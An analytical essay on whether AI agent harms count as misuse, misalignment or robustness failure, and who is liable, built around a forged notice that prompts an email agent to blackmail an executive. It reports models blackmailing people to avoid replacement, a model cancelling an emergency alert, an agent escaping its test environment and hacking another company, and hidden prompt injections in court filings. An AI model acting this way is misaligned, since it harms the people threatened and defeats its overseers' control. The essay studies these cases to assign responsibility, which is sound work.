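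Some philosophers think one cause can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends this view and notes that people often talk this way, for example when they ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Even if the view is right in general, the table treats the forger and the agent alike, so any ranking of the two would have to rest on something else, such as who behaved worse.

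The shares do not always add up to 200%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents disclosed data in 41.5% of the relevant scenarios with no attacker present. If a forged message doubled that rate to 83%, stopping the forger would prevent 50% of the leaks and using an agent that never leaked would prevent 100%, for a total of 150%.

Percentages also work across many events if each event counts once. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives weights to whole combinations of causes, and these weights add up to 100%. A company could report that 60% of its blackmail incidents combined a willing agent with a forgery and 40% combined a willing agent with a genuine notice. These figures would help with planning but would not divide the blame for any single email.

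### Recording several facts

An investigator can still ask about each cause separately. Wensink and colleagues consider it useful to separate outcomes in which a given cause played a role from those in which it did not. A record of the forged-note incident could answer four questions:

- Who meant harm? The forger did, and the model knowingly threatened someone.
- Who chose the act? The model did.
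- What did the model believe? It believed, falsely, that it was about to be replaced, and it knew that it was making a threat.
- Which safeguard failed? No one verified the notice, and the model's training did not stop it from using blackmail.

Some existing classification systems use more than one label for an incident or risk. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an aviation system that classifies the causes of an incident at four levels, including the organization and its supervision. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents to build a taxonomy that separates causes from responsible entities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and entity.

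*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from MIT, is probably the best-known scheme of this type for AI. It codes 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications by three causal factors. Entity is whether a human or an AI made the decision that led to the risk. Intent is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each factor also has the option "Other".

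All five versions of the email story take place after deployment. The table shows how the other two factors would probably apply.

| Case | Who meant harm | Safeguard that failed | Likely MIT entity and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested case | The user | The model's refusal of harmful requests | Human, intentional |
| Planted-instruction case | The outsider | Separation of instructions from data | Human, intentional |
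| Planted-facts case | The outsider and the model | Checks on the notice; the model's refusal to blackmail | Other, intentional |
| False-justification case | The outsider | Checks on the notice | Human, intentional |
| Natural case | The model | The model's refusal to blackmail | AI, intentional |

Three cases get the same code although different safeguards failed. The planted-facts case gets "Other" because Slattery and colleagues allow one option per factor and use "Other" when more than one applies. About 20% of their entity codes are "Other", including risks whose source is unclear. "Intentional" is also ambiguous here because it is unclear whose intention counts. The scheme would describe the case better if it recorded each party's intent separately.

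The repository also sorts risks by subject, which raises the same dispute over labels. The forged-note incident could fit four of the subjects listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*: attacks on AI systems, fraud and manipulation (which includes blackmail), AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of robustness. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects overlap, but they assign each risk only to the most relevant one.

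The scheme was designed to organize risks described in documents, where assigning a single category loses less information. MIT's incident tracker now applies it to real events, using language models that must pick one category per taxonomy. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests scoring every category's relevance instead. That would work for the forged note, as long as the scores don't have to add up to 100%.

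### The case for a single owner

Fuller records have practical drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the repair, lead the investigation and decide whether the event must be reported or counts toward a safety threshold. If a company files the forged note under both security and alignment, each team can correctly say that the other could have prevented the event, and it may end up with no team responsible for it.

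AI incidents already tend to go unanswered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database and found only 48, about 5%, tagged as having a response from a developer, deployer or other party. The database's sampling is biased, and unclear labels may have little to do with the low rate. But the low rate suggests that responsibility is easy to avoid even before anyone adds more labels.

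More questions also give reviewers more to disagree about. In the MIT tracker's pilot study, two experts rated ten incidents on several scales. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers would probably agree even less about what a model believed, because investigators cannot rely on its written reasoning.

Single-choice categories also make trends easy to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* shows the proportion of intentionally caused incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025, along with the proportion attributed to humans. If an incident could count as both human and AI, the human and AI proportions could add up to more than 100%, which might confuse readers. Still, a rise in "human" incidents is hard to interpret if it includes cases where the model chose the harmful act.

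An incident can have several labels and still have one owner, though, just as a hospital patient with three diagnoses can have one doctor in charge. A company could put its security team in charge whenever an incident involved an outsider's message, and require that team to send the developer a report on how the model behaved. This works best when everyone has agreed on the rule beforehand. It is harder between companies, because a deployer can take charge of an incident but usually cannot make the developer retrain the model.

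## Whether the readiness to misbehave is itself the flaw

People disagree about whether a model that would blackmail someone under certain conditions is defective before those conditions occur. Most agents that would resort to blackmail on learning that they will be replaced will never receive such news, and will sort mail for years without harming anyone. On the misalignment view, they are still flawed. A security specialist may say that nearly every model has some input that breaks it, so finding one proves little.

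### Fragile glass

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if it never breaks. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, the simple conditional analysis. An object is disposed to do M when C happens if and only if it would do M if C happened. On this account, an agent that would blackmail someone on reading the forged note has that disposition before anyone writes the note.

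The analysis goes wrong when something outside the object interferes. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it has the same structure as every other glass from its production line. Lewis concludes that it is still fragile, because dispositions depend on what a thing is like in itself (and perhaps on the laws of nature). The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird make a similar point about a glass in packing material, which "masks" the glass's fragility without removing it.

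Companies can protect themselves from an agent in much the same ways. A monitor might shut the agent down when it starts drafting a threat, or a filter might delete the threat before it is sent. The executive would receive nothing, but the agent would be as ready to threaten him as before. Lewis also describes Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to bother only because he has a very big brother. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, the safety of a filtered agent belongs to the filter, and a company that moves the agent to a system without the filter loses that safety.

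Some philosophers prefer to say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Lewis thinks this may just be a different way of describing the same facts. Either way, the company needs to know what the agent would do if the filter failed.

Interference can also produce the effect in an object that lacks the disposition, which philosophers call mimicry. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, an attacker could wait until the company announces a replacement, then break into an email agent's account and send the threat himself. A threat would follow the announcement every time, though the agent would have had no part in it.

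In the planted-facts case, by contrast, the forger supplies only the trigger, and the agent responds through the same process that a genuine notice would have set off. So this is not mimicry, and the forgery is no reason to deny that the agent was ready to blackmail.

Attacks that use meaningless strings of characters are closer to mimicry, since they may disrupt the model's processing instead of giving it something to respond to. Lewis thinks "fragile" applies only to things that break through a certain direct and standard process, but "lethal" can also cover indirect processes. He points out that HIV counts as a lethal virus even though other infections kill the patient after it has weakened the body's defenses. "Misaligned" seems to work more like "fragile" and "dangerous" more like "lethal", so a model that produces threats after reading gibberish is dangerous to deploy regardless of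 its values.

### Which cases count

A second weakness of the simple analysis is that it doesn't allow for degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) allows for degrees by proposing that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations that count as C.

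Their example is a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. The block is not fragile, because it would survive any other fall. Similarly, a crystal glass that would survive only one freak fall is still fragile.

Like the block, an agent could have a weakness that shows only in rare conditions. In most situations where an agent learns it is about to be replaced, a colleague would listen or the chief executive could be reached. Anthropic's researchers removed those options and revised the emails in their test scenario until two models blackmailed more often. If an agent blackmails only in a situation like that, someone who judges it by ordinary situations can fairly say that it isn't disposed to blackmail. But an attacker who knows which situation leads the agent to blackmail will try to create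 it.

This is the contrast between average and worst-case harm again, and here it helps to separate how often conditions arise from how the model responds to them. Let c stand for a specific set of conditions, P(c) for how often it arises in ordinary use, and P(harm | c) for the probability that the model does harm when it arises. Then:

average rate = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c)

worst case = max P(harm | c)

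Suppose the conditions that provoke a model to blackmail arise by accident in one task out of a million, and the model is otherwise harmless. If it blackmails 96% of the time under those conditions, as Claude Opus 4 did with both triggers present, it commits about one harmful act per million tasks. If an attacker can create the conditions at will, the same model does harm in 96% of attempts.

A low rate of misbehavior gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Without an attacker, a model that blackmails in 1% of provocations would do so once in 100 million tasks. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which may not be hard when each attempt is an email. Real attempts are not fully independent,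 because a failure may alert someone or teach the attacker what to change. Ordinary testing can also easily miss rates this low. A model with a true rate of 1% would complete 100 test runs without a harmful act about 37% of the time.

The average rate is a proportion of cases, weighted by how often each one arises. Usage records could supply rough weights, which partly answers a standard complaint about Manley and Wasserman's proposal, that no one knows how to compare proportions of infinitely many possible cases. But those weights apply only when there is no attacker, because an attacker would always choose whichever condition works best.

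*On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter, 2011) considers an object with a 99% chance of breaking in each kind of fall. The object might survive any particular fall, so it is not strictly true of any kind of fall that the object *would* break. An account of fragility built on such statements could wrongly imply that the object isn't fragile. Language models raise the same problem, because the same emails can lead to blackmail in one run and not in the next. Vetter's solution is to count every possible course of events separately, which for a model means counting individual runs. Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate then correctly counts as 96 cases in 100.

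Very different models can get the same score. One model might always blackmail in 1% of situations and never in the rest. Another might have a 1% chance of blackmailing in every situation. If all the situations are equally common, both models blackmail 1% of the time on average. But an attacker who finds a situation where the first model blackmails will succeed every time, while against the second model he has a 1% chance per attempt whatever he does. One proportion may be enough for Vetter, who is analyzing what words like "fragile" mean, but a security team needs to know how the blackmail is distributed across situations.

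The team also needs to know which conditions an outsider can bring about, because the worst case that matters in practice is the worst one under those conditions. An agent that reads only files written by two trusted engineers may have the same weakness as one that reads public email, but anyone is far less likely to trigger it.

A disposition to misbehave when provoked is not necessarily a defect. A fuse is disposed to melt under a heavy current, and one that didn't melt would be defective. To call a readiness to blackmail a flaw, we need a standard for how an agent should respond to provocation, and the obvious place to look is how people judge each other.

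### Predisposition and inducement in entrapment law

American courts have long distinguished people who were ready to commit a crime from people who were talked into it. Defendants can claim entrapment as a defense if government agents induced them to break the law.

In the US Supreme Court case *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer met Sherman at a doctor's office, where both were apparently being treated for drug addiction. The informer said his treatment wasn't working and asked where he could get narcotics. Sherman avoided the subject at first and gave in only after repeated appeals to his sympathy. The Court threw out his conviction. The majority applied the subjective test, which asks whether the defendant was already predisposed to commit the crime, and found that Sherman's two earlier convictions, nine and five years old, did not prove that he was.

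Justice Frankfurter and three colleagues agreed with the outcome but wanted an objective test, based on whether the police's conduct was likely to draw in only people who were ready to commit crimes, and not those who normally resist ordinary temptations. The defendant's record doesn't matter under this test.

In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the US Supreme Court considered when a defendant must have been predisposed to commit a crime. Government agencies spent 26 months writing to Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, through five fictitious organizations and an invented pen pal. Many of the letters argued against censorship. When the agencies then offered him child pornography, he ordered it. The Court reversed his conviction 5–4 because the government had not proved that his predisposition existed before its campaign and independently of it. Justice O'Connor dissented, noting that Jacobson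 had accepted both offers he received. She would have assessed his predisposition at the moment the government first suggested the crime.

The defense itself does not apply to the forged note. It limits what governments may do, and Frankfurter wrote that conduct is no less criminal when a private person tempted the defendant into it. But both tests help separate what an agent brought to the situation from what the attacker added.

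The subjective test is in one way easier to apply to a model than to a person. Prosecutors have to infer a person's earlier state of mind from indirect evidence, such as other crimes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, they can sometimes introduce evidence of other crimes for this purpose when it would otherwise be inadmissible. Researchers can start a fresh copy of the model that has had no contact with the attacker. If it responds to a single forged note with blackmail, the readiness was there before the note. Part of that readiness may come from the deployer, though. GPT-4.1 almost never blackmailed unless the deployer's instructions also gave it a conflicting goal.

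Jacobson's case is closer to a long campaign against an agent that keeps memories. An attacker might plant slightly slanted documents for weeks until the agent comes to see the executive as a danger to the company. A fresh copy might then pass the test that the compromised agent fails. Under the majority's rule, the attacker would have created the readiness. But the model already tended to let strangers lead it in that direction, and testers could look for that tendency by giving a fresh copy the same documents in the same order.

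Under the objective test, the forged note looks like a weak excuse. Companies often replace employees, and few of those employees respond with blackmail. Anthropic's full scenario put more pressure on the model, with a deadline only minutes or hours away, no one to appeal to and sometimes an assigned goal at stake. That is more than an ordinary temptation, but still far from enough for most people to expect a decent employee to commit blackmail.

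### Milgram's lesson about ordinary people

Expectations about how decent people will behave can be badly wrong. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked beforehand had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

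Small changes to the experiment sharply reduced the share of participants who gave the maximum shock. Only about a fifth did so when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 4 of 40 did when two other supposed participants refused to continue. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 chose the maximum.

Philosophers known as situationists see such results as a challenge to ordinary ideas about character. Gilbert Harman doubted that people have character traits as usually understood. John Doris argued that people have few broad traits, such as compassion, but may have narrow ones tied to particular kinds of situation. A situationist about AI could say that the blackmail results show how strongly well-chosen emails can influence a model's behavior, but show very little about its values.

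One reply is that a situation cannot explain why individuals who face it behave differently. Fourteen of Milgram's 40 participants stopped before the end. Anthropic gave every model essentially the same emails, and blackmail rates ranged from about zero to 96%. Something about the models must explain that range, even if it is a narrow habit rather than a general lack of scruples.

Other philosophers reply that virtue is rare. If most people will hurt a stranger on an experimenter's orders, then most people fall short of virtue, and the standard for it doesn't change. Gopal Sreenivasan has objected that observing each person once is weak evidence of a trait, because a trait should show over many occasions and depends on how the person understands the situation. His point about repetition strengthens the case against a model, since researchers can run the same model hundreds of times. His point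 about understanding is a reason to exclude runs in which the model misunderstood what it was doing.

Milgram's participants were also following orders, and the experimenter told worried participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. The experiment is more like a mixture of planted instructions and false justification than like the forged note, which contains no request. The 65% obedience rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would think of blackmail on their own.

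Situationism gives good reason to distrust broad verdicts such as "this model is malicious" or "this model is honest", because behavior in one setting may be weak evidence of behavior in another. But it gives no reason to doubt a narrow disposition that appears repeatedly in the same setting. The narrow disposition is also the one an attacker can use.

### Compared with whom?

An ideal agent would never blackmail anyone over its own replacement, however it learned of the plan. By that standard, any model with a blackmail rate above zero is flawed. A rate of zero is a reasonable goal for failures of choice, where the act would be wrong even if the agent's beliefs were true. But the standard doesn't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 provocations from one that fails nearly every time, so it doesn't help a developer decide which problem to fix first. It is also too strict for failures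 of belief, because no agent can detect every forgery.

A competent employee is a more natural standard, because the agent is often doing an employee's job, but it is too lenient in one respect. People differ, so a letter that provokes one human assistant may have no effect on another. Thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, however, and an attacker who finds a letter that works on one copy can send it to the rest. Suppose 1% of human assistants would blackmail someone after receiving a certain letter. An attacker who sent it to 1,000 companies could expect about ten threats. If the companies all used a model that was vulnerable to that letter, he could expect close to 1,000. A model that is as reliable as a good employee on average can therefore be a greater risk.

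Comparing a model with others shows what developers can already achieve. Several 2026 models almost never respond to Anthropic's test emails with blackmail, so the developer of a model that usually does has little excuse. But the comparison doesn't set a minimum standard. Most of the models that Anthropic tested in 2025 usually blackmailed when both triggers were present, so a model could be typical of that group and still be unfit to manage email.

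Comparing the AI to an employee is the best starting point for deciding whether a disposition is a flaw, because the standard comes from what people may reasonably ask of someone with that job. But an agent that strangers can write to needs a stricter limit on how often it misbehaves than an employee would, and the performance of other models shows how strict that limit can realistically be.

### The actor and the character

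All of this assumes that the blackmail reveals something about the model. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute question that assumption in *Lessons from a Chimp*, where they compare work on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape research lost its funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and reported that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

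Summerfield and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when researchers write an elaborate story, leave one unethical route to the goal and report that the model took it. They argue that an actor's performance as a gangster who betrays his friends doesn't reveal what the actor believes or how he behaves offstage. They describe language models as able to take on many roles, so a model's behavior in a role that a scenario suggests may be poor evidence of what it would do in a less contrived setting.

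They add that reports of scheming often seem menacing because of the cover story. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and no one would be alarmed. They regard many reports of scheming as formally the same. That seems right for some results, such as GPT-4.1's blackmail, which depended on a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's direction. The comparison fits Opus 4 less well, since that model usually blackmailed even without such a conflict. The cover story also matters more than the comparison allows. An agent that is safe to employ should treat threatening someone's marriage differently from choosing a dessert, and a test with desserts could not show whether it does.

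*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests a reply to the claim that a misbehaving model was "only playing a character", though it was not written as one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah agree that a language model learns to simulate characters while learning to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Its traits are therefore a key factor in what the AI system does. On this account, the claim settles much less than it seems to, because the character is the one with access to the company's email, and what it does there has real effects.

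Marks and colleagues also distinguish meaningless attack strings from ordinary text. They suggest that such strings exploit bugs in the underlying model, which keeps simulating the Assistant, but badly, as if someone had got a story's author drunk. A forged replacement notice doesn't need such a bug, because the Assistant character understands the notice and responds to it.

Their account leaves open how much of the model's behavior the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own aims and merely plays the Assistant to one that is a neutral engine running the simulation. One experiment suggests that the character and the underlying model are not cleanly separated. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's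 water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless problem 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences seemed to affect the outcome even though the model was writing the user's words.

They also suggest that a model might simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant turns bad. The misbehavior would then come from the plot rather than the Assistant's character. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a drama. By DeepMind's test, though, a readiness to act out such a plot would still count as misalignment.

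The role-play objection is strongest as a warning against predicting real behavior from test scenarios. A model that blackmails because the scenario reads like fiction may behave better when the emails are real. The available evidence suggests otherwise, since Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it concluded that the situation was real, though this comparison relies on the model's own classification of the runs. Playing a role also wouldn't excuse harm to real people, and a tendency to take on whatever role the surrounding text suggests would be a serious weakness in an agent that reads strangers' email, because an attacker could forge an email that suggests a harmful role.

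### When the readiness is an alignment flaw

A readiness to do harm is an alignment flaw if the harm comes from the model's own way of responding to what it reads, if the act would be wrong even if the model's beliefs were true, and if we would expect a decent employee to resist the provocation. The table applies these conditions to what testers might find.

| What testers find | Alignment flaw? | Why |
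|---|---|---|
| The agent blackmails over a routine replacement, however they word the notice | Yes | Nothing in the notice could justify the threat |
| It sends a mock threat after a convincing notice of a drill | No | The act would be acceptable if the notice were genuine |
| It writes threats after a meaningless string, and stops when they change a few characters | Probably not | The string seems to disrupt the model, not give it a reason |
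| It blackmails only after weeks of slanted documents | Partly | The attacker shaped the motive, but the agent let strangers shape it |
| It blackmails only when it believes this will prevent a massacre | Doubtful | Many decent people might do the same |

Even when the readiness to misbehave is not itself the flaw, a model may be unsafe to deploy. The agent that sends the mock threat is too easy to fool, and the one that fails on gibberish input needs to be made more robust.

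The test does not depend on how often the conditions arise. Someone who counts only ordinary use could fairly say that a model that misbehaves only under conditions no one creates by accident is, as a whole, no more misaligned than the concrete block is fragile. But the narrower disposition to blackmail under those conditions exists before anyone discovers it. If nobody outside the company can reach the agent, the developer may reasonably fix other problems first. Once the agent has a public email address, anyone who can write a convincing note could trigger the blackmail.

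## Who is responsible for the harm

Suppose the executive who received the agent's threat wants compensation. Nobody can sue the agent, and it has no money. The forger intended the harm, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The developer trained the model, and the executive's own company connected it to the inbox.

People who call the event misuse put most of the responsibility on the forger and hold the developer responsible only for its safeguards. Those who call it misalignment hold the developer responsible because the model was already disposed to blackmail before the note arrived. Those who call it a robustness failure tend to divide responsibility between the developer, which released a model that hostile input could provoke into blackmail, and the deployer, which let strangers write to the model and let it send mail without review.

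Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, allows several defendants to be liable for the same injury, so a court would not have to choose one of these labels. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, complains that public debate tends to assign all the responsibility to either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system, although courts have long had ways to divide liability. In the planted-facts case, a judge could examine each party's conduct separately.

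| Party | Contribution to the threat | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forger | Sent false news of a replacement | Meant to cause harm |
| Developer | Trained a model that blackmails when told it will be replaced | Knew of this, or should have, and neither fixed it nor warned customers |
| Deployer | Let strangers reach the agent and let it send mail without approval | Skipped checks that a careful company would have made |
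| User | Gave the agent its daily tasks | Ignored warnings or gave it more freedom than the work required |

### When a criminal comes between

Many people feel that a careless company should not pay for a criminal's act. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes law students who begin with this view and two defenses that reflect it. One is that people generally have no duty to protect others from harm. The other is that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a new cause that replaces the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause of the harm.

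The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, limits the second defense. Under section 448, a third person's crime is normally a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it. This rule does not apply if the defendant realized, or should have realized, that such an opportunity might arise and that someone might use it. Under section 449, if conduct is negligent because a third person might act in a certain way, the defendant remains liable when the third person does so, even if the act is a crime.

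The Michigan Supreme Court quoted both sections in *Johnston v. Harris* (1972), in which a robber attacked a tenant in the unlocked, badly lit entrance of an apartment building. Leaving such an entrance unlocked is careless mainly because a robber might come in, so it would be odd if the robber's attack excused the landlord.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that is known to respond badly to forged threats. Suppose the developer's own tests show that a model usually resorts to blackmail when it learns it will be replaced, but the developer sells it for managing email anyway and doesn't mention the tests. This is careless partly because someone might send the model false news of a replacement. If someone does, section 449 prevents the developer from using the forgery as an excuse. The section would also apply to a company that had read the test results and still gave the agent a public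 email address and permission to send mail without review.

The rule is less helpful to the victim if the weakness was obscure. If the forger had found a string of gibberish that no one had reason to try, the parties would argue over what the developer should have realized. Yao discusses a proposal to judge foreseeability for alignment failures as a class, on the grounds that the class is foreseeable even when a specific failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

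Section 449 removes a defense, but the executive would still have to show that the defendant owed him a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The last point could be difficult to show, because negligence law often gives no remedy for purely emotional or economic injury. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend the duty of care to such injuries when a model causes them by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer, a standard that blackmail would clearly meet.

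Ramakrishnan also proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. It is less clear how the doctrine would apply to the fake security drill, because the mock threat looks like blackmail to the executive, but the model believed he had agreed to it.

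The newer Restatement (Third) treats people who make a wrong possible like any other careless defendant, and some scholars think the law has gone too far in doing so. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that this approach denies the existence of a problem judges have long struggled with. Their objection gives the misuse view some support, since selling a model that a forger can provoke is different from provoking it. But the older Restatement sections already allow for that difference by excusing the defendant unless the crime was foreseeable.

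The model's own choice also comes between the developer and the harm. But a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defense. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Srinivasan (2026). It does not determine how the developer, deployer and user should share the cost.

### Court decisions and legal proposals

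No reported decision seems to have settled who is liable when an outsider manipulates an agent into doing harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that no established doctrine exists even for autonomous agent failures in general. The closest rulings punish people who planted instructions, whether or not the instructions worked.

Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* (2026) describes two court cases in which people hid instructions to AI in filings. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid a message in tiny white type, telling any AI that reviewed the filing to agree with him. The court did not use AI to review filings, but in August 2026 the judge sanctioned him anyway because "the wrong lies in the attempt." In May, a Brazilian labor court fined two lawyers about $16,000 for a similar message, which the court's AI system caught. These attackers were easy to identify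 because they were parties or lawyers in the case, but someone who forges an email from a false address is much harder to find.

Criminal law may also be hard to apply to the forger. The main US computer crime statute punishes people who access a computer without authorization. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that someone who plants text for an agent never accesses the system directly, and the agent is authorized to access it. Prosecutors might still be able to charge the forger with another crime, such as fraud.

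California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is closer to the natural case because the state does not allege that an outside attacker was involved. According to NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an experimental agent escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the resulting profits. It has not proved its allegations, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI was also both the developer and the deployer, so the case may offer little guidance on how to divide responsibility for a forged note.

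Yao proposes a more detailed way to divide responsibility, based on the agent's logs. A court would ask whether a person had given the agent an overall objective, whether a chain of logged steps connected that objective to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as one affecting a third party, without getting confirmation.

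If the agent used an unauthorized method to pursue its assigned goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal but not the method. Liability may fall on whoever gave the agent too much freedom. If the agent pursued a new goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons work for private purposes. The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability, which applies even if the developer was not careless.

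Under this scheme, responsibility could differ between the two triggers in Anthropic's blackmail study. If an agent blackmails someone only to avoid replacement, it has pursued an aim unrelated to its task of answering mail, which suggests the developer is responsible. The deployer's instructions matter more if the agent does it to "serve American interests", because it has then used an unauthorized means to a goal the deployer gave it.

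However, the logs may not show which of these happened, because a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal its motives. Yao's four example cases also involve no outside attacker, so a court applying the scheme to a forged note would need a separate rule for the forger's role, such as section 449.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that agents need such new frameworks, because he thinks AI is mostly like other products and existing law needs only targeted changes. For example, courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have helped. He also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The executive could then cite Anthropic's conclusion that the blackmail by its Claude 4 models came largely from a gap in their safety training.

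### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, the executive might not have to show that anyone was careless. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a victim to prove that a product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product. According to the introductory notes in the directive's adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, even if customers only use the software over the internet.

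A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Under the introductory notes, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that the behavior causes. The executive could therefore argue that the agent was insecure, which resembles the robustness view, or that it behaved in a way no one should have to expect, which resembles the misalignment view. The executive could also make both arguments, since they support the same claim.

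The forger's part would not reduce the manufacturer's liability either. Under Article 13, liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The example in the notes is someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article covers any third-party act, so it should not matter that the forged note contained no command. The victim's own fault can reduce the award, for example if he negligently failed to install a security update.

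The main obstacle is that the directive covers only some kinds of damage. It compensates individuals, not companies, for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and some losses of private property and data. Purely economic loss and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves. An executive who became clinically depressed after the threat might have a claim, but one who was distressed for a weekend and then recovered probably would not. The rules are a much better fit for Anthropic's more extreme scenario, in which a model cancelled an emergency alert and left a man to die.

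Under the directive, a company that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, but one that builds its own agent around a developer's model may be, since the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. The model would then be a component. If a defect in the model made the whole agent defective, the executive could recover the full amount from either company. The developer could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design, for instance because the deployer had removed an approval step. That argument would be weaker if the model tended to write threats regardless of how the deployer had set it up.

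A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Developers would struggle to prove this about a model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced, because Anthropic published its results on that behavior in June 2025.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The date in the original text was December 9, but an official correction published in May 2026 changed it. The EU's 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. A model already on sale could come under the new rules if a later update changed it substantially, because such an update counts as a new release under the notes.

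### What is known about the Binance theft

Several parties may share responsibility for the October 2026 theft from Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarizes the company's initial report. In June, an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they invited another employee to a fake job interview and sent a coding assignment that infected the employee's work computer.

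On October 20, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to reach two other engineers' devices. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials to carry out the theft.

Little is known about the AI tool's role in the attack. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes a Binance statement that refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited a flaw in the tool. Neither article identifies the model behind the tool or explains what the attackers told it to do.

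IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft. North Korea denies involvement. The article also reports that the FBI did not publicly establish how the attackers got in, and that Binance has promised a fuller technical report. The theft is therefore not evidence that a model chose to do harm.

The thieves are clearly guilty, whoever they were. Binance deployed the AI tool and had good reason to expect an attack. By its own count, it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, many of which used similar tactics. If its internal controls were careless, the reasoning behind section 449 suggests that the theft would not excuse that carelessness.

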